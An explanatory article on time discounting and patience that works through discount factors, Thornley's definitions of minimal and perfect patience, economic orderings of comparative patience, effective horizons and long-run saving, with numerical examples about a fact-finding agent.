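# Time discounting and patience: how much utility an agent gives up now for more later

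## Utility now and utility later: the basic model

Time discounting means giving a benefit or cost less weight the later it comes. Patience is the willingness to give up something now for more later, so an agent that discounts more heavily is less patient. Economists use these ideas to describe how people save and borrow, philosophers argue over whether it is rational to care less about next year than about today, and computer scientists build a discount into many programs that learn by trial and error. All three groups mostly use the same simple mathematics to work out how much a delayed gain is worth now.

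### Trajectories as lists of utilities

The agent in the basic model can be a person, a firm or a machine. *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's paper on designing artificial agents that let people switch them off, describes an agent in terms that also apply to people and firms. Time is divided into timesteps. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action, and together these determine how likely each possible next state is. A trajectory is a sequence of these states and actions. The length of a timestep depends on how often the agent acts, because each action begins a new one.

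The agent has preferences over trajectories. Faced with two of them, it may prefer one or be indifferent, and Thornley also leaves room for an agent that does not rank the pair at all. (Readers who dislike talk of machines preferring things can take it as shorthand for a machine that acts as if it preferred them.)

Utility is a number that measures how well the agent achieves its goals at a given timestep. In Thornley's example, an agent's job is to discover facts, and its utility at each timestep is the number it discovers then. If it finds six facts, then two, and then its work ends, the trajectory is the list ⟨6, 2⟩. The list leaves out which facts the agent found and how it found them. These details don't matter if the agent is indifferent between any two trajectories with the same utility at each timestep. Thornley explicitly assumes this indifference, but only between trajectories in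 which the agent's shutdown button is pressed at the same timestep or is never pressed.

### Weighting utility by its delay

Suppose the fact-finding agent has two timesteps left. It can search with the tools it has, which yields the easy facts at once and few afterwards, ⟨6, 2⟩. Or it can spend half of the first step building an index, which yields ⟨3, 6⟩. Building the index yields more facts in total, nine rather than eight. Whether the agent builds it depends on how much it values a fact found at the next step compared with one found now.

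A discount function D supplies that weight for every delay. Utility now has weight D(0) = 1, utility one step later has weight D(1), and so on. The value of a trajectory is the weighted sum

V = D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

where u₀ is utility now and u₁ is utility one step later. In the simplest case each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, the discount factor δ, so that D(k) = δᵏ. (Machine-learning papers write γ for the same thing.) The discount rate is the proportion by which the weight falls per unit of time, here 1 − δ per step. With δ = 0.9 the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, and the discount rate is 10% per step.

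For an agent with δ = 0.9, the quick search is worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 and the index is worth 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4, so it builds the index. For an agent with δ = 0.5, the values are 7 and 6, so it takes the quick search. The two options tie when 6 + 2δ = 3 + 6δ, which gives δ = 0.75. An agent with a higher discount factor gives up three facts now for four more at the next step, while an agent with a lower one takes the quick search. An agent with δ = 1 is perfectly patient and chooses the option that yields more facts in total.

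The definition of the discount rate and the unit of time can both confuse a reader who moves between fields. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a long review of the economics and psychology, writes the discount function as D(k) = (1/(1 + ρ))ᵏ and calls ρ the discount rate, as in compound interest. A discount factor of 0.9 then corresponds to a rate of about 11.1%, where the definition above gives 10%. The difference is negligible at low rates. The unit of time matters much more. An agent that acts once a year and has δ = 0.9 gives utility ten years away more than a third of the weight of utility now. An agent that acts once a second, with the same δ, gives utility one minute away less than 0.2% of that weight.

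Adding up weighted utilities assumes, among other things, that the sizes of the numbers matter and not just their order. Suppose the agent with δ = 0.9 has each utility replaced by its cube. More facts at a step still get a higher number than fewer, but the quick search now scores 216 + 0.9 × 8 = 223.2 and the index 27 + 0.9 × 216 = 221.4, so the agent switches to the quick search. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) makes the general point that a discounted sum needs utilities whose differences are comparable. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the choice, and neither does adding a constant to each, at least when the trajectories are equally long.

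The sum also leaves out any value an agent might place on the pattern of utility over time. With δ = 0.5, the steady ⟨4, 4, 4⟩ and the erratic ⟨6, 0, 4⟩ are both worth 7, so the agent cannot favour the first for being steady. People do seem to care about pattern. Frederick and colleagues cite an experiment by Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) in which most subjects, offered otherwise identical jobs, preferred wages that rose over time to wages that stayed flat or fell, although anyone who discounts should want the larger payments first.

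Economists usually add two further assumptions. The first is that what a person consumes in one period does not affect how she ranks options in another, so last night's Italian dinner has no bearing on whether she wants Italian or Thai tonight. The second is that the same discount function applies to every kind of good. Otherwise, as Frederick and colleagues remark, one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference" separately. These assumptions describe people only roughly, but they cause few problems for a fact-finding agent with one kind of output.

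In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations grow richer than others, and traced part of the answer to motives such as care for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasures. In 1928 Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save if later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. Paul Samuelson combined the motives into a single discount rate in a 1937 article. Fievet argues that Samuelson's main purpose was to measure utility from the way a person spreads spending over time, and that discounting was a means to that. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and he warned that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed." Economists adopted the formula anyway, both to describe behaviour and as a standard for public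 policy.

### Other reasons to want something sooner

Pure time preference is caring less about utility only because it comes later. Frederick and colleagues distinguish it from time discounting in the broad sense, which includes every reason for giving a future consequence less weight. Three other reasons are common: the later benefit may never arrive, the recipient may be richer by then and need it less, and something received now can be used or invested in the meantime. An agent with no pure time preference (δ = 1) can still discount future benefits for all three reasons.

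Other reasons for wanting money sooner can easily pass for impatience. If someone chooses 100 dollars today over 105 dollars in a year, the usual calculation gives her a discount rate above 5%. Choices like this, between money sooner and more money later, were still the most common way to estimate time preferences when *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field. But she might take the 100 dollars even if she did not discount utility at all.

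Someone who chooses 100 dollars today over 105 in a year may be able to invest the money. At 7% interest, 100 dollars today becomes 107 in a year, which beats 105 for anyone who wants more money next year. If people can also borrow at 7%, even a very impatient person takes the 100. At 3% interest, a patient person waits for the 105. An impatient person should choose the 105 too, because she can borrow almost 102 dollars today and repay the loan out of the 105. In both cases the choice depends on the interest rate, so we can't infer from it how either person weighs utility.

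She may doubt that the money will come. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the payer defaults, the promise of 105 dollars is worth 94.50 on average. Frederick and colleagues report a Dutch experiment by Keren and Roelofsma (1995) that suggests how much certainty matters. Of respondents choosing between 100 florins now and 110 in a month, 82% took the money now. When each option was instead a 50% chance of the same sum, only 39% chose the earlier one. The delay was the same for both groups, so it is hard to attribute the whole 82% to a dislike of waiting.

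Or she may expect to be better off next year. Suppose she spends 20,000 dollars this year and will spend 22,000 next year, and the utility of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she already spends. Then 100 dollars now adds 100/20,000 = 0.0050 units of utility, while 105 dollars next year adds 105/22,000, or about 0.0048. She takes the 100 because it adds more utility, even though she weights both years equally. Irving Fisher's 1930 analysis suggests looking at trades where the person consumes the same amount in both periods, so that differences in need don't affect the choice. Inflation can also lead her to take the 100, because if prices rise 6% over the year, 105 dollars next year will buy what about 99 buys today.

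People may still have a pure time preference despite all this, and the investment explanation in particular is limited. If people treated such offers as financial problems, the discount rates researchers infer from their choices would be close to the market interest rate, but they are far higher. Someone with several thousand dollars in an account paying 4% has no financial reason to prefer 100 dollars today to 150 in a year, yet people do make that choice.

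The best evidence for this that Frederick and colleagues discuss comes from the American military. When the forces shrank in the 1990s, they offered more than 60,000 employees a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. A typical serviceman could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The two options generally had equal present value at a discount rate of 17.5%, when the interest rate was 7%. Warner and Pleeter (2001) found that over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. The stakes were large and the payer was credible. The yearly payments weren't protected against inflation, which had averaged 4.2% over the preceding four years, but that accounts for only part of a 17.5% rate.

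Most people who take the early money are therefore not doing interest calculations, but they do not necessarily discount utility at 17.5%, or at the 60% that some surveys produce. Some may have needed cash and been unable to borrow at anything near the market rate. The curvature of utility can also make the discount rate for dollars differ from the rate for utility. A person who is indifferent between 100 dollars this year and 200 next year has a dollar discount rate of 100%, but if 200 dollars gives her less than twice the utility of 100, her utility discount rate is lower. Chapman (1996) separately measured how much her subjects valued different sums, used this to convert dollars into utility, and found utility discount rates well below the dollar rates.

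Frederick and colleagues use a prototypical survey by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989) to show why pure time preference is hard to measure. Respondents imagined that they had come to collect money they had earned, but that the "financially solid" public institute that owed it was temporarily short of funds. They then named the later sum that would make up for waiting. Their answers implied annual discount rates between 9% and 60%. But respondents had some reason to doubt that an institute short of funds would pay later, they had lived through three-digit inflation, and the instructions invited them to think about their future finances. Frederick and colleagues allow that, without these confounds, there might be no pure time preference left in the data. Nobody had tested this by running the survey without them.

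The fact-finding agent's choices are easier to interpret because its utilities are given. When it builds an index, the later benefit is already included as the 6 in ⟨3, 6⟩, so only the weight on the 6 is unknown. An observer who has to infer both the utilities and the weights has a harder task, even when no money is involved. As Fievet explains, Fishburn and Rubinstein proved in 1982 that the same preferences over time can fit many different discount rates, each paired with its own utility function.

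Suppose an observer sees an agent choose only between single finds, each of x facts after a delay of t steps. One hypothesis is that utility equals x and δ is 0.81, and another is that utility equals the square root of x and δ is 0.9. The values under the first hypothesis are exactly the squares of the values under the second, so both fit the observed choices equally well, although the discount rate is 19% under the first and 10% under the second. Choices between trajectories with several finds can distinguish the two. If the agent chooses between ⟨9, 0⟩ and ⟨4, 4⟩, the values are 9 and 7.24 under the first hypothesis, so the agent would take the nine facts at once. Under the second, the values are 3 and 3.8, so it would spread its discoveries over both steps.

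## Minimal patience and perfect patience

With δ = 0.5, the fact-finding agent turns down an index that would change ⟨6, 2⟩ into ⟨3, 6⟩. But it would accept one that yielded nine facts at the second step, because ⟨3, 9⟩ would be worth 7.5 to it, against 7 for the quick search. Almost any agent will wait if the reward is large enough, so calling an agent patient conveys little. Thornley therefore defines two exact conditions. A perfectly patient agent does not care about the order in which utilities arrive. A minimally patient agent need only be willing, in at least one case, to give up utility earlier for more utility later.

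### The two definitions

An agent is perfectly patient if it is indifferent between any two trajectories whose utilities are the same numbers in a different order. Thornley's example is the pair ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩, where the last entry marks the timestep at which someone presses the agent's shutdown button and the trajectory ends. Both contain the utilities 0, 1, 3 and 4, so a perfectly patient agent finds them equally good. An agent with δ = 0.9 values them at about 6.35 and 6.67, and prefers the second because its larger utilities come sooner.

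If an agent adds up weighted utilities, perfect patience fixes its whole discount function. A trajectory whose only utility is one unit now contains the same numbers as a trajectory whose only utility is one unit t steps later. A perfectly patient agent must therefore be indifferent between them, so D(t) = D(0) = 1 for every t.

Minimal patience takes longer to state. Start from a trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i is the utility at one timestep and j is the utility at a later one. The letters a, b and c stand for whatever utilities come before, between and after those two, and any of them can be empty. An agent is minimally patient if there is at least one such trajectory, some positive number e, and some numbers k and l for which

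1. the agent would rather have ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ than the starting trajectory, and
2. it would rather keep the starting trajectory than switch to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

In the acceptance clause (1), the agent gives up e units of utility at the earlier step and gets ke later, so k is the gain ratio, the units of later utility gained per unit given up. (This k is unrelated to the delay k in D(k).) In the refusal clause (2), the agent declines to gain e at the earlier step and lose le later. Take an agent with δ = 0.9 that starts from ⟨6, 2⟩, worth 7.8, and let e = 1 and k = l = 2. It prefers ⟨5, 4⟩, worth 8.6, and refuses ⟨7, 0⟩, worth 7, so it is minimally patient, which requires only one such example.

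The refusal clause is redundant for an agent that adds up weighted utilities. Taking one more unit now and losing two later changes the sum by exactly as much as the opposite trade, with the sign reversed, so any ratio that satisfies one clause satisfies the other. The clause does matter for some other agents, such as a fact-finder that ranks trajectories by the sum of the squares of its finds. Starting from ⟨1, 1⟩, worth 2, it would accept ⟨0, 2⟩, worth 4, but it would just as readily accept ⟨2, 0⟩. It gives up the earlier fact because it prefers its facts bunched together, not because it is patient, and the refusal clause stops this trade from counting. The agent still qualifies through other trades, since from ⟨1, 3⟩ it accepts ⟨0, 4⟩ and refuses ⟨2, 2⟩. Thornley also needs the refusal clause because his theorem about shutdown buttons has to cover both agents that would rather shut down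 and agents that would rather keep running.

A perfectly patient agent is indifferent between every pair of reordered trajectories, so a single exception shows that an agent is not perfectly patient. For example, an agent that weights all its timesteps equally except the thousandth is not perfectly patient. Minimal patience requires only that the agent would accept at least one suitable trade. One example is enough to establish it, but no number of refused trades can rule it out, because the agent might still accept an offer with a higher k.

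### Any positive discount factor is enough

Every agent that adds up utilities with a constant discount factor δ above 0 is minimally patient. Suppose i and j are at consecutive timesteps. Giving up e now and getting ke at the next step changes the value of the trajectory by −e + δke, which is positive when k > 1/δ. Gaining e now and losing le at the next step changes it by e − δle, which is negative when l > 1/δ. The definition sets no upper limit on k or l, so both can be chosen to exceed 1/δ, and the agent then satisfies both clauses.

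An agent with δ = 0.01 meets the definition of minimal patience, though few people would call it patient. It gives utility at the next step one hundredth of the weight of utility now. Since 1/δ is 100, k = l = 101 is enough, because the agent would give up one fact now for 101 at the next step, which it values at 1.01. For a reward two steps away, it would need more than 10,000 facts for each one given up, but the definition lets us choose the trade, so a trade between consecutive steps is enough.

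The agent may never meet an offer this good. Suppose it can find at most ten facts in any timestep, and facts come only in whole numbers. Then the most it can get at the next step in return for one fact now is worth 0.1 to it, so it will never give up a fact. It is still minimally patient, because the definition concerns its preferences between lists of utilities, including lists it can't bring about. We can therefore predict very little about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it is minimally patient, so Thornley holds that a useful agent must be willing to make many such trades, at ratios that aren't too large.

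An agent with δ = 0 does lack minimal patience. Thornley describes agents without minimal patience as always maximising utility at the next timestep and ignoring everything after it. Since each new action begins a new timestep, he expects they would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". This description fits δ = 0 but not all other agents that lack minimal patience. Consider an agent that always prefers more facts at the first step, however many it loses later, and uses later steps only to break ties. It prefers ⟨1, 5⟩ to ⟨1, 3⟩, so it doesn't ignore the second step. But it also prefers ⟨1, 0⟩ to ⟨0, 1,000,000⟩, and no k would change that. No positive discount factor describes this agent, since any positive factor would imply some k that it accepts.

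### Patient in one sense and not the other

Despite their names, perfect patience does not imply minimal patience. An agent that is indifferent between all trajectories is also indifferent between reorderings, so it is perfectly patient. But it is not minimally patient, because both clauses of minimal patience require a strict preference and it has none.

Perfect patience comes close to implying minimal patience if the agent also prefers more utility to less at each timestep. A perfectly patient agent is indifferent between ⟨1, 0⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩. If it also prefers ⟨0, 2⟩ to ⟨0, 1⟩, and its preferences are transitive, it prefers ⟨0, 2⟩ to ⟨1, 0⟩, which satisfies the acceptance clause with k = 2. To satisfy the refusal clause starting from ⟨1, 0⟩, it must also turn down ⟨2, −l⟩ for some l, so some later loss must be big enough to outweigh one extra unit now. An agent with δ = 1 that adds up its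 utilities meets this requirement with any l above 1.

Minimal patience doesn't imply perfect patience either. An agent with δ = 0.9 shows this, and so does an agent that gives later utility more weight. Suppose the weight rises by a tenth with each step, so that δ = 1.1. This agent prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨1, 0⟩, so it isn't indifferent to order and isn't perfectly patient. It is minimally patient, and needs only a k above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For example, it would give up 100 facts now for 95 at the next step. If a more patient agent is one that accepts a smaller k, this agent is more patient than a perfectly patient one that adds up its utilities. Perfect patience therefore means neutrality about timing, not the greatest possible patience.

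The definition of minimal patience also assumes that the agent wants more utility. An agent that preferred finding fewer facts would satisfy both clauses with k = l = ½, since it would gladly give up one fact now for half of one later. This isn't a serious problem for the definition, because such an agent would get higher utility from finding fewer facts.

A perfectly patient agent need not treat one unit of utility now as a fair exchange for one unit later. Suppose an agent ranks trajectories by the sum of the square roots of its utilities, with equal weight on every timestep. Reordering the utilities doesn't change this sum, so the agent is perfectly patient. Yet it would refuse to exchange ⟨50, 50⟩ for ⟨0, 101⟩, because the sum of square roots would fall from about 14.1 to about 10.0, even though total utility would rise from 100 to 101. It would refuse ⟨101, 0⟩ for the same reason. The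 agent dislikes having all its utility in one timestep, whichever one it is.

Many other rules are also perfectly patient. For example, an agent is perfectly patient if it cares only about its best timestep, or only about its worst. When economists or computer scientists speak of an agent with δ = 1, they usually mean one that adds up its utilities. Perfect patience implies trading utility one for one between timesteps under that assumption, but not by itself.

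### Longer and shorter trajectories

Reordering a trajectory's utilities doesn't change its length, so perfect patience doesn't determine how an agent chooses between trajectories of different lengths, such as ⟨6, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩. An agent that adds up its utilities prefers the longer trajectory (10 versus 6), while an agent that averages them per timestep prefers the shorter one (6 versus 5). Both agents are perfectly patient, and they agree on every choice between trajectories of the same length. A perfectly patient agent could also be indifferent between all trajectories of different lengths, or not rank them against each other.

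Thornley's fact-finding example needs a further assumption to compare trajectories of different lengths. The agent must be indifferent between ⟨a, shutdown⟩ and ⟨a, 0, shutdown⟩ for any a, so that an extra timestep in which it finds nothing makes a trajectory neither better nor worse. We can then add zeros to the shorter trajectory until both are the same length. An agent that values trajectories by their average violates this assumption, because adding an empty timestep to ⟨6, shutdown⟩ lowers the average from 6 to 3.

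Nor does the definition extend smoothly to trajectories that never end, where even a simple sum of utilities may be infinite.

### When one agent is more patient than another

Most agents fall between δ = 0.01 and δ = 1, and the gain ratio k can be used to compare their patience. For a given starting trajectory, pair of timesteps and sacrifice e, an agent is indifferent at some value of k and accepts the trade at any higher value. The agent with the lower threshold is more patient in that case. Thornley suggests that a fact-finding agent must prefer ⟨0, 101⟩ to ⟨50, 0⟩ to exceed even a low standard of usefulness. The gain ratio in this trade is 2.02, so an agent with a constant discount factor accepts if δ is greater than about 0.495.

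For an agent that adds up weighted utilities, the smallest k between one timestep and the next depends only on the discount function. *Decreasing Impatience*, a 2021 paper on discount functions, measures an agent's impatience between two periods by the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one. The smallest k is the inverse of that ratio, which can change from one pair of timesteps to another. Suppose one agent gives the next three timesteps, starting now, the weights 1, 0.9 and 0.5, while another gives them 1, 0.8 and 0.7. To wait one step, the first agent needs k above 1.11 and the second needs k above 1.25, so the first looks more patient. To wait two steps, they need k above 2 and 1.43 respectively, so the first now looks less patient.

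In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) leave the agents in such cases unranked. They call the discount function β more patient than α if the ratio β/α never falls as the delay grows. They prove that this holds exactly when the agent with β picks a later payoff over an earlier one whenever the agent with α does. The more patient agent's smallest k is then no larger for any pair of dates. Among constant discount factors, the higher one is always more patient. In the example above, the ratio of the second agent's weights to the first's goes from 1 to 0.89 and then to 1.4, so neither agent is more patient. Quah and Strulovici call an agent perfectly patient when its discount function is 1 at every delay, but their definition doesn't require weights to fall with delay, so the agent with δ = 1.1 again counts as more patient than a perfectly patient one.

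Their ordering also helps to predict when an agent will stop doing something. Suppose an agent can end a project at any time, can't influence its payoffs, and never gets a negative payoff from ending it. Then a more patient agent stops no sooner than a less patient one, even if the payoffs are uncertain. For instance, a more patient job seeker searches for longer. This result can fail when the conditions don't hold. If the task is a chore that becomes more unpleasant the longer it is left, a patient agent may do it at once while an impatient one puts it off until the last minute.

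Quah and Strulovici also give a case in which the agent can influence what happens, and greater patience makes it finish earlier. An agent travels along a line from position 0 at speed 1 or speed 2. Before position 1, it gains utility at a rate of 1 if it goes slowly and loses utility at a rate of 0.01 if it goes fast. Between positions 1 and 10 it gains a large utility M per unit of time at either speed, and beyond 10 it loses M. Every agent therefore goes slowly from 1 to 10 and stops there. If M is large enough, a patient agent accepts a small early loss to reach the later gain sooner, so it rushes to position 1 and finishes after 9.5 units of time. A very impatient agent starts slowly because M is too far off to matter to it, so it finishes later.

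### Differences in the utility function

Discount functions alone don't always show which of two agents is more patient, because the agents may also value amounts differently. In *Delay aversion*, Benoît and Ok (2007) compare two people who can spread a fixed wealth over time as they like. The first has the higher discount factor and values consumption at its face amount, while the second has the lower discount factor and values consumption at its square root. If their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8 and each has 100 units to divide between two periods, the first consumes all 100 at once, since each unit she saves loses a tenth of its value. The second saves 39 units for the later period, because the square root makes her want to even out her consumption, and an observer would therefore call her the more patient of the two.

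Benoît and Ok therefore compare agents by their choices. Two agents expect the same stream of consumption, and each is offered either an extra amount at one date or another extra amount at a later date. B is more delay averse than A if B prefers the earlier amount whenever A does, whatever the stream, dates and amounts. In terms of the gain ratio, B never accepts a smaller k than A does, from any starting point. This condition is so strict that it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If B is more delay averse than A and both have constant discount factors, B must have the lower factor. But a lower factor isn't enough to make B more delay averse unless the two agents value amounts in the same way.

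For very small trades, the smallest acceptable k is the marginal rate of intertemporal substitution. Benoît and Ok show that, when the utility functions are smooth, B is more delay averse than A exactly when B's rate is at least as high as A's between any two dates and at any levels of consumption. Mutlu (2013), in *Delay Aversion Under a General Class of Preferences*, extends the result to smooth preferences that need not be represented by a sum of utilities, and shows that comparing consecutive periods is enough in that case.

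Benoît and Ok prove that a more delay averse agent turns down every investment that a less delay averse one turns down, even when the returns arrive over many periods. They also show that if two countries have the same initial capital and the same technology, and each plans its saving optimally, the less delay averse country's capital stock never falls below the other's. Economists already knew this for countries that differ only in their discount factors, but Benoît and Ok's result also allows the countries' utility functions to differ.

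The agent that sums square roots and the agent that simply sums are both perfectly patient, but the ordering is so strict that neither is less delay averse than the other. From ⟨50, 50⟩, the square-root agent gives up all 50 of its earlier units only if k is above 3. From ⟨100, 0⟩, it gives up 50 if k is above about 0.17, so nine later units are enough. The summing agent needs k above 1 in both cases.

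Benoît and Ok propose a second ordering that separates impatience from a liking for evenness by comparing agents only when they start from a flat stream. An agent that expects ⟨0, 10, 10⟩ and takes an extra 10 at once may only be filling a gap, but one that expects ⟨10, 10, 10⟩ has no gap to fill. All perfectly patient agents that want more utility make the same choices when they start from a flat stream. Adding 10 to the first entry gives the same numbers as adding 10 to the last, so these agents are indifferent about when the 10 comes and take whichever extra amount is larger.

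Once agents discount, their utility functions affect even this comparison. Let the summing agent and the square-root agent both have δ = 0.9 and start from ⟨50, 50⟩. To forgo an extra 150 now, the summing agent needs more than 166.7 at the next step and the square-root agent needs more than 172.8, so the square-root agent seems more impatient. If each must instead lose either 30 now or a larger amount at the next step, the summing agent will put off the loss if the later amount is below 33.3, but the square-root agent will do so only if it is below 32.5, so now the summing agent seems more impatient. Benoît and Ok prove that agents sharing a discount function with falling weights can't be ranked by impatience unless their utility functions are the same up to scale.

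In *Comparative Patience*, Whitmeyer (2024) instead starts from the idea that a more patient agent should be less bothered by delay. He compares two trajectories of non-negative utilities with the same total, one a delayed version of the other. Alice is more patient than Bob if the delay never reduces the trajectory's value by a larger share for her than for him. With two timesteps, this ordering agrees with Quah and Strulovici's. With three or more, it is stricter, and a higher discount factor no longer guarantees greater patience.

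Suppose Alice has δ = 0.9 and Bob has δ = 0.5, and the trajectory ⟨10, 0, 0, 1, 0⟩ becomes ⟨10, 0, 0, 0, 1⟩. Alice's value falls by 0.68%, from 10.729 to about 10.656, and Bob's falls by 0.62%, from 10.125 to 10.0625. For a fixed number of timesteps, Alice is always the more patient of the two if her discount factor is close enough to 1. When trajectories have no end, Whitmeyer's ordering never ranks two agents with different constant discount factors.

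Whitmeyer calls the endless case "troubling". Bob minds the delay less than Alice because he already gave the fourth timestep so little weight. Yet he demands more than two units at the next step for each unit he gives up now, while Alice accepts anything above 1.11. If patience is the willingness to give up utility now for more later, then Alice is more patient, and Quah and Strulovici's ordering ranks agents correctly when they value amounts alike.

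## Constant discounting and the price of waiting

Economists call discounting by a constant factor δ "exponential" because the delay n is the exponent in the weight δⁿ. The single number δ then determines how much later utility the agent needs in exchange for giving up some earlier utility, whatever the delay.

### The most an agent will pay

Suppose an agent can give up x units of utility now and get one unit n steps later. The trade changes the value of its trajectory by −x + δⁿ. The agent accepts if x is below δⁿ, refuses if x is above it, and is indifferent if the two are equal. So δⁿ is the most it will pay now for one later unit:

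| Discount factor | 1 step later | 10 steps later | 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Small differences in δ compound with delay. The agent with δ = 0.99 will give up only a tenth more now than the agent with δ = 0.9 for a unit at the next step, but 2.6 times as much for a unit ten steps away and nearly 14,000 times as much for a unit a hundred steps away. The smallest acceptable gain ratio k is the inverse of the figure in the table. To wait a hundred steps, the agent with δ = 0.99 needs about 2.7 units for each one it gives up, and the agent with δ = 0.9 needs about 37,600.

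With constant discounting, how much an agent will give up at one date for a unit of utility at a later one depends only on the gap between the dates. An agent with δ = 0.9 will give up at most about 0.35 units now for one unit ten steps later, and it will plan to make the same trade between steps 1,000 and 1,010. It still accepts that trade when step 1,000 arrives, so it is time-consistent. Agents whose discount rate changes with delay generally lack this consistency.

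### Horizon, half-life and permanent gains

Under constant discounting, the weight on future utility never drops to zero, but the sum of all the weights gives a rough figure for how far ahead an agent looks. This sum, S = 1 + δ + δ² + …, is the effective horizon. Multiplying S by δ gives the same sum without its first term, so S − δS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − δ). An agent with δ = 0.9 values one unit at every step forever at 10, as much as a perfectly patient agent would value one unit at each of ten steps.

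Utility beyond the horizon still counts. The share of the total weight that lies n or more steps away is δⁿ, which the table above also gives. An agent with δ = 0.9 has a horizon of 10 steps and places 35% of its weight beyond it. For δ = 0.99, the figures are 100 steps and 37%.

The half-life is the delay at which the weight falls to one half. Solving δʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2 / (−ln δ), which is about 0.69 times the effective horizon when δ is close to 1.

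A permanent gain of one unit of utility per step, starting at the next step, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). This is the most utility an agent will give up now for the gain, and it equals the effective horizon minus the current step.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Half-life | Value of 1 per step from the next step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 10 steps | about 7 steps | 9 |
| δ = 0.99 | 100 steps | about 69 steps | 99 |
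| δ = 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 693 steps | 999 |

Suppose the fact-finding agent can find five facts per step forever. It could instead stop for m steps to rebuild its search tools, then find six facts per step from then on. Carrying on is worth 5/(1 − δ) and rebuilding is worth 6δᵐ/(1 − δ), so the agent rebuilds if δᵐ is above 5/6. It will stop for at most one step if δ = 0.9, 18 steps if δ = 0.99, and 182 steps if δ = 0.999.

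These values are very sensitive to δ when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising δ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant, perpetual gain over 10% more valuable, while raising it from 0.900 to 0.901 adds only about 1%. Rounding the third decimal place can therefore noticeably change which long projects an agent takes on.

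All these figures are measured in steps, so an agent with δ = 0.99 has a half-life of 69 seconds if it acts once a second and 69 days if it acts once a day. Even the agent that acts once a day is impatient by human standards, since it would need about 39 units a year from now for each unit it gives up today.

Changing how often an agent acts changes its patience unless someone adjusts δ too. If an agent with a daily δ of 0.99 switches to hourly steps, it needs a δ of about 0.99958, the 24th root of 0.99, to treat delays as it did before. If δ stays at 0.99, the half-life drops from 69 days to 69 hours.

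### Saving, and who ends up with the capital

Suppose an agent lives off its wealth. At each step it consumes some and saves the rest, and each unit saved becomes R units at the next step. Its utility from consuming c is log c, so a little extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1/c.

If the agent consumes c now and c′ at the next step, saving one more small unit costs it 1/c in utility now. The saving grows to R units, each worth δ/c′ to the agent. Under the best plan the cost and the benefit are equal, which gives c′ = δRc. Consumption n steps ahead is therefore (δR)ⁿc, but the agent only has to set aside δⁿc for it today, because savings grow by Rⁿ in the meantime. The amounts set aside must add up to its wealth w:

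c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ) = w, so c = (1 − δ)w.

At each step the agent consumes its wealth divided by its effective horizon, regardless of the return R. A higher return makes saving more rewarding but also lets the agent afford more consumption now, and with logarithmic utility the two effects exactly cancel.

Two agents start with 100 units each and earn 3% per step. One has δ = 0.99 and consumes 1% of its wealth each step, while the other has δ = 0.95 and consumes 5%. At first the impatient agent consumes five times as much. But each agent's wealth is multiplied by δR at every step, so the patient agent's grows by about 2% and the impatient agent's shrinks by about 2%. After 39 steps they consume roughly the same amount. After 100 steps the patient agent has about 703 units and the other about 11. The ratio of their wealth, (0.99/0.95)¹⁰⁰ or about 62, would be the same for any return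 they both earn.

At a return of 3%, wealth stays constant only if δ is exactly 1/1.03, or about 0.971. In *Recursive Utility*, a survey of alternatives to the constant discount factor, Becker and Boyd (2002) regard this as a defect of the standard model. At a fixed interest rate, a consumer tries to save or borrow without limit, except in the "knife-edge case" where her rate of impatience equals the interest rate. The economist Hayashi is likewise uneasy about the implication that households split into those whose wealth shrinks towards zero or subsistence and those whose wealth grows forever.

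In a whole economy, the return falls as the patient save, because capital becomes more plentiful and each further unit earns less. This continues until the most patient agents no longer want to add to their capital. With our two agents, that happens when R = 1/0.99, a return of about 1%. The agent with δ = 0.95 would need a return above 5% to maintain its wealth, so it runs it down. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient would end up owning all the capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which households cannot borrow freely and the less patient ones end up living on their wages. If they can borrow freely, according to Becker and Boyd, they eventually consume nothing because all their wages go to servicing their debts.

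Any difference in patience is enough for this result, but a small one may take a very long time to matter. If two agents start with equal wealth, earn equal returns and have yearly discount factors of 0.990 and 0.989, the more patient one needs nearly 700 years to become twice as rich as the other.

The same reasoning implies that, in the long run, the after-tax return on capital must equal the most patient agent's rate of time preference, about 1% in our example. If the government taxes the return at 50%, the agent lets its capital shrink until the return before tax is about 2%. Owners then earn as much after tax per unit of capital as before, while workers earn lower wages because they have less capital to work with. Becker and Boyd suggest that the model overstates the welfare cost of such a tax, because the after-tax return can't adjust.

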